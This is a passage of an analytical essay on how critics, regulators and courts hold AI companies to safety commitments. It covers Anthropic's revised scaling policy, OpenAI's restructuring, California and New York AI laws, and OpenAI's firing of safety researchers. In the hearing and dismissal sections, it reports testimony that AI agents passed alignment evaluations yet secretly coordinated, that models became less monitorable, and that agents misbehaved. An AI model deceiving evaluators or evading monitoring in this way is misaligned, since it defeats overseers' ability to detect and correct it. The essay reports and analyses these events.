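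On a strict reading of the text, Anthropic did not break its promise to pause, because it withdrew the promise before a pause was required. It wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen, and Mowshowitz doesn't identify a moment when the old rules required a pause and Anthropic refused. The policy also sets out a procedure for changing it. Under version 3, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Habryka accepts that earlier versions allowed revision too.

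But a company that can revise a promise still shouldn't present it as fixed. Earlier, in an online argument, Evan Hubinger told a critic of the policy that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. He has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. People outside this circle understood it the same way. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West says the pledge meant that Anthropic would stop building systems it could no longer control.

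Drake Thomas, who supports version 3, conceded that he and other employees had made the early commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, though he had seen few specific examples of people making important decisions because of it.

Anthropic also cannot defend version 3 as a restatement of the old exception, because version 3 allows it to cross a threshold first. The old exception applied when a rival was about to cross a threshold without proper safeguards, and it assumed that Anthropic would add little to the danger. The charge that Anthropic gave people false assurance is therefore well supported, though the charge that it broke its own rules is not.

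Whether version 3 is a bad policy depends largely on the two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

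Suppose instead that Anthropic and a rival are level, and the rival's safeguards are weak or secret. Neither promise applies then, which is a serious gap because companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race. Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", according to the Future of Life Institute. That is harsher than Anthropic's text, which does not forbid the release but requires the company to disclose significant risks and explain why the benefits justify them. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve.

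Anthropic must also get an outside review, but only if a "highly capable" model is involved and the public report is heavily redacted. The definition of "highly capable" is one reason the dispute over whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of research matters. METR's November estimate of a doubling used a different baseline, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the estimate is close enough to make the question urgent.

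The new reports count in the policy's favour. METR's correction of Anthropic's staff survey applied to one of these reports, and outsiders could not have found the mistake if Anthropic had published only its conclusion. On balance, version 3 gives outsiders better information about Anthropic but puts less pressure on it to pause. How much safety was lost depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused, which even some of its critics doubted. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic does take a long pause that really hurts the company.

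### Two corrections after outside checks

In March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden White House. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how it was meeting them. The correction was small, but Anthropic was clearly responding to the watchdog's specific complaint.

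Google's missing safety report is a more important case. In July 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House they would publish a report on every significant new model. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without one. Critics asked for the report, and anyone could check whether Google had published it. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish the report when the model became generally available.

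Google published a safety report in mid-April, about two months before the model's general release. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* describes the delay and the thin report that followed. The criticism probably made some difference, because Google published earlier than it had said it would. But Google was also opening the model to more users that month, and no public document shows why it moved the date. Google's reporting seems to have improved since then. It published a safety report with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, although by then European law also required documentation of such models.

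### When nothing enforces the promise

Critics of version 3 have achieved much less. Thomas says staff were discussing something like it as early as January 2025, so Anthropic had settled on a direction long before outsiders saw the text. The Future of Life Institute then asked Anthropic to reverse the change to its pause commitments. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, so it was still willing to revise the document. But Amodei's November essay rejected pausing, and his September promise to give evaluators access met a different demand.

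Outside checking may have influenced one detail of version 3. In December 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative pointed out that complaints about breaches of the policy went to the officer responsible for carrying it out. Two months later, in version 3, Anthropic promised staff a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic did not say that the criticism was the reason for the change.

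These cases suggest that checking works best when the company can comply easily. Google only had to publish a document and Anthropic only had to restore some text, whereas keeping a promise to pause could cost billions of dollars. Critics couldn't make Anthropic keep that promise, but they did make the company explain at length why it was dropping it. Employees, recruits and lawmakers could use the explanation, including Karnofsky's admission that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation.

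Checking can also discourage companies from promising anything specific. Karnofsky complained that people treated the first policy as sacred, and said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had expected that. Mowshowitz replied that only public anger enforced the commitments. Both have a point. If critics punish every revision equally, a cautious company will write goals too vague to miss, but companies can promise anything without being held to it if every revision is forgiven. Critics could reasonably follow Greenblatt's example from 2025 and save their harshest judgement for changes that a company makes without explanation or just before a rule would bind it.

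A company that never promised anything can also escape this kind of criticism. One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than OpenAI for caring less about safety. An index that applies the same standards to every company partly solves this problem. DeepSeek and Mistral, for example, each got an F because they had not published a framework.

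California's SB 53 gives some published promises legal force, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. The state may therefore enforce that document, while the more ambitious goals in the RSP remain voluntary.

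## Attorneys general, courts and lawmakers

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company could enforce it. Attorneys general, judges and lawmakers can compel a company to act, and some critics have tried to persuade them to do so. Critics who do this give up some control, because the officials decide what to demand and when to settle.

### OpenAI's duty to humanity

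OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, rather than to anyone's private gain. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

A nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so state attorneys general supervise it on the public's behalf. Two of them had authority over OpenAI: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, its state of incorporation, and Rob Bonta of California, where it holds its assets. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

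In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit company to raise money from investors. The nonprofit kept full control of it, and OpenAI capped what investors could earn. With a cap of 100 times the investment, for example, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would receive shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

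### The open letter and the court brief

In April 2025 a group of critics asked Bonta and Jennings in an open letter to stop the plan. More than 30 experts signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. She did not count Page Hedley, an organiser who had also worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz signed too.

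Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) argued that OpenAI's nonprofit could not sell its control at any price, because its purpose was to make AGI go well and no sum of money would buy back the influence it already had. The letter compared such a sale to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. It asked the attorneys general to preserve six safeguards, several of which Sam Altman had described to Congress in 2023 as keeping OpenAI focused on its mission.

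OpenAI mainly answered that it had to compete. In a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) described its restructuring as a way to pursue its mission while competing against companies focused on private gain. According to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a freelance journalist's account in Obsolete, OpenAI also told him that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role. This argument has some merit, since control of a company that can't pay for computing power would not be worth much. The critics replied that OpenAI's success helps humanity only if OpenAI is a better winner than its competitors, and that the nonprofit's legal duty was the best reason to think it would be.

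On 11 April, Lawrence Lessig asked a federal judge to accept a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). The former employees argued that giving up the nonprofit's control would "fundamentally violate its mission", according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit*.

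The judge refused the former employees' brief. She wrote in her order, quoted in the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. She had accepted an earlier brief from the advocacy group Encode when she was considering whether to block the restructuring. The former employees had mostly inside knowledge to offer, which the judge had no use for at that stage. An attorney general can take such evidence at any point in a review.

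### OpenAI changes its plan

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it decided this because it had heard from "civic leaders" and talked with both attorneys general. Jennings's office more bluntly credited the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

The organisers of the open letter welcomed the announcement but doubted that it changed much. A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained to the attorneys general that a shareholder with voting control can choose the directors of a public benefit corporation, but those directors must still balance the mission against profit. If the nonprofit fired them for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same duty and might make the same choice. In Delaware, only large shareholders can sue to enforce such a company's public purpose, and there was no reported case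 of any doing so.

They therefore asked that OpenAI write into the new company's certificate of incorporation that the mission comes before every other interest. They also asked that it give the nonprofit enough power to enforce this, including the power to fire directors and executives, or set up some other equally strong oversight.

Investors seemed content with the May plan. SoftBank reaffirmed that it would invest up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). This suggests the nonprofit's control was not the main obstacle to raising money, or that investors did not expect it to restrain the company much. The plan also removed the caps on their profits.

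### The terms of October 2025

In late October, Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for about twenty conditions. The table is based on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| Safeguard | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
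| Nonprofit control | Manages the business | None | Appoints directors, can remove them, and can block releases on safety grounds |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the conditions |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Not by default | Kept in OpenAI's Charter |
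| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company grows tenfold |

The critics' most valuable gain is probably the power of the OpenAI nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI can't end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court will settle disputes. Senior executives must be available to meet Attorney General Rob Bonta's office every quarter. The nonprofit must also give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its own rights, and it must pay for experts to help him assess the change.

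These powers depend on people who may not want to use them. When the deal closed, the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who sat only on the nonprofit's. The terms required a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board within a year. The company's board decides which of its own members are independent. According to Obsolete, three of those it counted ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or stood to benefit from its success. Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the directors in a year by a two-thirds vote. The committee's exact powers partly depend on a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published.

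OpenAI's promise to help a safer competitor is weaker than it looks in the table. OpenAI must publish the Charter that contains the promise, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

The critics lost on the profit caps and on who would govern AGI. The caps matter only if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is also when the public would lose most from their removal. Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. The nonprofit could also have a reason to favour speed, because it gets extra shares only if the company's share price rises tenfold within 15 years.

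Hedley and his fellow organisers called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. Others thought the deal had many gaps, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Todor Markov, a former employee who had joined the court brief, told Obsolete that the deal was better than he had expected. Stopping a release that management wants would show that the committee is independent.

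### How much credit the campaign deserves

This case does unusually well on the five questions about influence. The critics made specific requests in writing, and OpenAI had published its earlier plan, so anyone can compare both with the result. The terms should also last longer than a voluntary promise, since both attorneys general can go to court over them.

Other causes are harder to rule out. Jennings had begun her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the open letter, and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. A separate coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and unions was pressing Bonta to make sure the nonprofit got a fair price. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to fend off a takeover by Musk, so some form of nonprofit control was already under discussion. The attorneys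 general also had their own reasons to demand more on safety. In September 2025 they wrote angrily to OpenAI's board about deaths linked to ChatGPT.

The critics more plausibly influenced the October terms than the May announcement. In May they had explained why voting control was not enough and asked for the company's certificate of incorporation to give the mission priority. By October it did, though only on safety and security. The attorneys general could have thought of this remedy themselves, but it was a technical one that neither Musk's takeover bid nor the deaths would have suggested.

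Musk's lawsuit was the main remaining threat to the restructuring. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), his lawyer said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk owned a competitor, so he was a poor champion for people who wanted OpenAI to live up to its purpose. But his suit produced evidence that critics could never have obtained themselves, including Ilya Sutskever's testimony about his memo on Altman.

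Attorneys general could use this power only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Most of its competitors did not start as charities, so critics who want to bind the whole industry need a statute.

### SB 1047 and its friendly critics

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and guard against "critical harms" such as mass casualties. Encode was one of its sponsors. Much of the industry opposed the bill, but Anthropic offered to support it if Wiener changed it.

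In a letter that July, Anthropic asked the state to hold companies liable after a catastrophe rather than punish them for poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. A court could then consider how good a company's safety plan had been. Anthropic also wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. It argued that nobody yet knew which practices worked, so detailed rules might make companies follow the wrong ones.

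Wiener accepted many but not all of these requests in August. The amended bill created no new agency. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop dangerous conduct, but could generally seek penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. This limit on penalties addressed a reasonable worry about premature rules, but it also weakened the bill for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, without fully endorsing the bill, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain of this.

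OpenAI opposed the bill the same week. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees, replied in an open letter that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but OpenAI was now opposing an actual bill. They doubted that Congress would act in time, and contrasted OpenAI's opposition with Anthropic's willingness to propose amendments. OpenAI answered that the letter misrepresented its position.

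More than a hundred current and former employees of frontier companies later urged Newsom to sign. He vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller models might be just as dangerous. Anthropic's amendments had won the company over, but they did not address his stated objection.

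### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom appointed an expert panel on the subject, and Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which required much less of companies. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, a similar bill whose first draft was closer to SB 1047. The table shows what each draft required a company to do to prevent a catastrophe, and what the state could do if the company failed.

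| Text | The company's duty | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 before August 2024 | Give "reasonable assurance" that its model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | Seek penalties before any harm |
| SB 1047 as passed | Take "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk | Seek a court order; seek penalties mainly after harm or for an imminent threat |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
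| RAISE as passed, June 2025 | Not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Seek up to $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| RAISE with the changes agreed at signing, December 2025 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Both states ended up letting companies write much of the standard themselves. SB 53 allows penalties before anyone gets hurt, which Anthropic had resisted in 2024. But the state can penalize a company only for breaking the transparency rules or its own published framework, so a company with a weak framework is less likely to be penalized than one that fails to follow an ambitious framework.

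New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after its sponsors agreed to bring it much closer to California's law, SB 53. One remaining difference is that New York requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The New York law was due to take effect in January 2027. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote. California returned to outside checks in 2026 with its laws on evaluators and auditors.

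SB 53 enacted most of its sponsors' main requests: published frameworks, incident reports and protection for some whistleblowers. Several companies had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mainly added a penalty for ignoring their own frameworks. That still matters, because a company can no longer abandon its framework altogether whenever competitors speed up.

Newsom's panel also deserves much of the credit, because it recommended greater transparency and gave the governor a version he could support. European rules made the law cheaper for companies too, since they required similar documents. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed European or federal arrangements as complying with California's rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September and lost little by doing so, because it already did most of what the bill required. Without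 the fight over SB 1047 there might have been no panel and no second bill, so SB 1047's supporters can fairly claim to have put the law on the agenda. But the panel and the companies had more influence over how demanding the law was.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It is harder to withdraw than a company's promise, but Congress could override it, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

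### Testimony in New York City

Critics can also help officials by telling them what to ask. On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council called all 51 members to a hearing on ten AI bills. It was the full council's first hearing since 2022, according to Stan (2026) in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. Speaker Julie Menin had told Fortune beforehand that the council was not trying to stifle innovation, Gioino (2026) reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*.

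Jacob Coxon appeared voluntarily and said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He also said that employees have become careless about checking the companies' code, most of which AI now writes. Kokotajlo, who testified under subpoena, said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and still coordinated in secret (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*).

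Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind that June, also testified under subpoena. He described trying to stop a Google contract with the Pentagon that, he said, contained no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". He had sent Demis Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, and by Turner's account Google signed before they had finished reviewing them.

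The New York City Council also heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, in what it had announced as the companies' first public testimony under oath since the summer's incidents. *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (McDonough, 2026) reports that their policy staff could not put a number on the worst-case risk. That may have been honest, because nobody can calculate such a risk reliably. But Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had already published his own estimate.

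SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to take the company to court. EPIC, a privacy group, urged the council to address harms already affecting New Yorkers rather than concentrate on catastrophe.

By early December, the council did not appear to have voted on the ten bills, and a city has little power over how companies train models elsewhere. The hearing's main value was therefore its sworn record, which state and federal lawmakers can use. Any witness who lied under oath could also be prosecuted.

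### The Senate bills and the White House accord

Coxon's warning had also reached Congress. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members had called for urgent action within days. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch". Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of the people who made them.

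At the end of September, senators tried to pass two AI safety bills by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Lau and colleagues report that Republicans blocked both. One was Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026), Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for consent on 29 September and Ted Cruz of Texas objected.

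An objection stops only the shortcut, so the Senate could still have debated and voted on the bills. But Warner expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November, which left little time. There was no sign in early December that either bill had passed, and each will lapse in January unless it passes first. Many Democrats had told Solender that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority, and they will have one in January.

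The day Cruz objected, Trump signed the White House accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to Lau and colleagues, each company promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, bring in outside auditors, and let an independent committee examine the auditors' findings.

Critics had been asking for this kind of outside scrutiny for years, and the accord covers SpaceXAI, which had not committed to matching Amodei's offer of access for evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but not a fine. It also let the companies and the White House cite progress while Congress passed nothing. Some states wanted more, and Florida was seeking that month to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

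The accord was still voluntary in December. OpenAI counted its programme for embedded assessors towards it, on terms that OpenAI had largely set itself.

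## Firings, subpoenas and other penalties

About six weeks before OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, it fired three of its own safety staff, including the employee who had handled its technical dealings with METR. The three believe the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outsiders. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. A year earlier, the company's lawyers had demanded private messages from nonprofits that criticised it, which OpenAI also said it did for legitimate reasons.

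### Three dismissals in one week

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had worked on AI safety for years. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which OpenAI later chose as an assessor. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, and the three say she coined the term "pacing". Korbak had been investigating why OpenAI's Astra models had become less monitorable, meaning that people were less able to follow the models' reasoning and catch misbehaviour.

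The table combines statements from Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and their posts on X that week.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitorability; technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face inquiry | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that were still being written |
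| Balesni | Tests for misalignment; monitorability; helped with the Hugging Face inquiry | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team; co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked for its removal, and opened a sensitive email by accident |

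Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said nobody told him which of his statements to METR were wrong, and that he received nothing in writing.

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three researchers had handled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October it added that it had dismissed them after a "thorough investigation", CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, but it did not publicly describe a particular violation. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it said in general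 terms that its work depends on a great deal of trust.

### The letter and the memo

The three addressed their four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do things that had been normal a month earlier, and they made three requests:

1. OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors. It should not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping METR or narrowing auditors' access.
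2. It should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models. While safety depends on monitoring, neither OpenAI nor its competitors should go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
3. It should publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI had accepted these requests before the public saw them. It gave NPR an internal memo that it said it had shared with staff on 7 October, the day before the three posted their letter. In the memo, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns. According to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company's public statement two days later praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas but stood by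 the decision to dismiss them.

A company can agree with an employee's opinions and still dismiss him for breaking a rule. But agreeing was easy, because OpenAI's statement on monitorability called for a commitment from the whole industry, itself included, whereas the three had asked OpenAI to stop making the problem worse.

### What each side has shown

No one disputes that OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack, or that Korbak was their technical contact. Wang admits that she opened an executive's email.

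The main dispute is whether the three fired researchers leaked confidential information. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source for a September article in The Information about a supposedly less monitorable design. They say the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

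Later reports named the outside expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with him (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Greenblatt was one of the outsiders OpenAI had let in to investigate the attack, so some contact with him was part of the work. Many careful people use disappearing messages, but the setting also erases evidence that might have cleared the researchers, and an employer that already suspects a leak will naturally hold it against them.

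OpenAI has not shown which information left the company, who received it or which rule this broke. The three have not shown that OpenAI dismissed them because of their views. Balesni wrote only that he believed it had. OpenAI's own statements are also hard to reconcile. It did not link the dismissals to METR when Forlini asked, but it told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that the mishandling included that work. METR might be able to clarify what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment, and it depended on OpenAI for access.

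Wang's account would be the easiest to check. She says she reported the mistake to the executive within minutes and twice asked the IT department to remove her access. If she did both, OpenAI has the messages. Dismissing someone for an accident she reported at once would be very harsh, unless the company knows of something worse, as it claims.

### What happened afterwards

OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors in November, so the worst fear the three had about METR did not come true. Their fear of narrower access was better founded. Apollo Research's assessors, for example, can't talk freely with staff whom OpenAI has not approved. This gives employees the clearer rule the letter requested, but it is much more restrictive than the three wanted.

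The dismissals' effect on the remaining staff is harder to determine. Wang wrote that employees were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit her and her colleagues, and that the lesson for everyone else was that they could be next. She and the other two had good sources inside the company but also a stake in the answer. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that would test the claim.

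On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They sent 11 sets of questions about what the three had shared and whether the company had dismissed others for raising concerns, with answers due on 13 November. According to Constantin, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning the two employees' warnings about weak monitoring. That omission may explain the Democrats' tone.

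The signers belonged to the minority party, so they could not compel OpenAI to reply. Starting in January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the answers.

### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner from its superalignment team in April 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important technical secrets. He said he sent the memo to a couple of board members after a serious security incident, and that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for doing so.

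Months later, the company accused him of leaking. He had shared a paper of ideas about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

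OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his dismissal. She also disputed his description of the company's security. If his account of his exit conversation is accurate, it is better evidence of retaliation than anything the three have published, but he is the only public source for it.

He and Balesni both say that they removed sensitive details before sharing documents and that such sharing was normal at the time. OpenAI had more than two years to explain what safety researchers could show outsiders, but Korbak and colleagues were still asking for that explanation in October 2026.

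OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in January 2026, in a case that didn't involve confidential information. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with adults. She feared it would harm some users and doubted that OpenAI could keep it away from teenagers or reliably block material about child exploitation.

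OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called that allegation "absolutely false". The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. In March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely, so others there probably shared some of her doubts, but that is little evidence of why she lost her job. A company can't easily publish the evidence in a discrimination case without exposing the person who complained, and without that evidence outsiders can't tell whose account is true.

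### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In each of these cases, the employee had objected to something and OpenAI gave another reason for the dismissal. This pattern may reflect which dismissals get reported, because journalists are much more likely to cover one when the person was a critic. OpenAI has thousands of employees and must dismiss some every year for ordinary misconduct, but few of those cases reach a newspaper.

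Firing an employee who broke a rule can still be retaliation. Suppose 200 employees break an information rule in a year and 20 of them are outspoken critics. The company fires three of the critics and three of the other 180. Critics are nine times as likely to lose their jobs (15 per cent against 1.7 per cent), even though all six people broke the rule. Outsiders would need the company's disciplinary records to notice this. Even then, the company could argue that safety researchers talk to outsiders more than other staff do, so their violations tend to be more serious.

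The timing of the October dismissals is also ambiguous. Nolan reports that, in the same week, OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents and received an investigative subpoena from California's attorney general. A company in that position might want to silence people who know embarrassing things. It also has good reason to be strict about who releases information, because an inaccurate or partial disclosure could get it into more trouble.

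The three have little legal protection. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. If no law protects such disclosures, OpenAI may never have to prove its reasons in court.

A dismissal can frighten colleagues even when it is justified, because they learn of the punishment without seeing the evidence. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks a frank call to an evaluator carries a 2 per cent chance of dismissal. Her expected loss from the call is $40,000, and she personally gains nothing from it. She would make the call without worrying if she knew that the company had fired someone for selling model designs, but she may skip it if she has heard only that someone "mishandled sensitive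 information".

OpenAI could reduce this effect without publishing secrets, for example by giving dismissed employees written reasons or by letting an outside lawyer examine the file and publish a conclusion. The board's safety committee, to which the three wrote, could ask for such a review.

### The case for strict confidentiality

A frontier AI company has stronger reasons than most to punish leaks, because its secrets could help a competitor or a hostile government catch up. The October dismissals, for example, followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. Aschenbrenner himself had complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely, and following his advice would probably have meant watching staff more closely.

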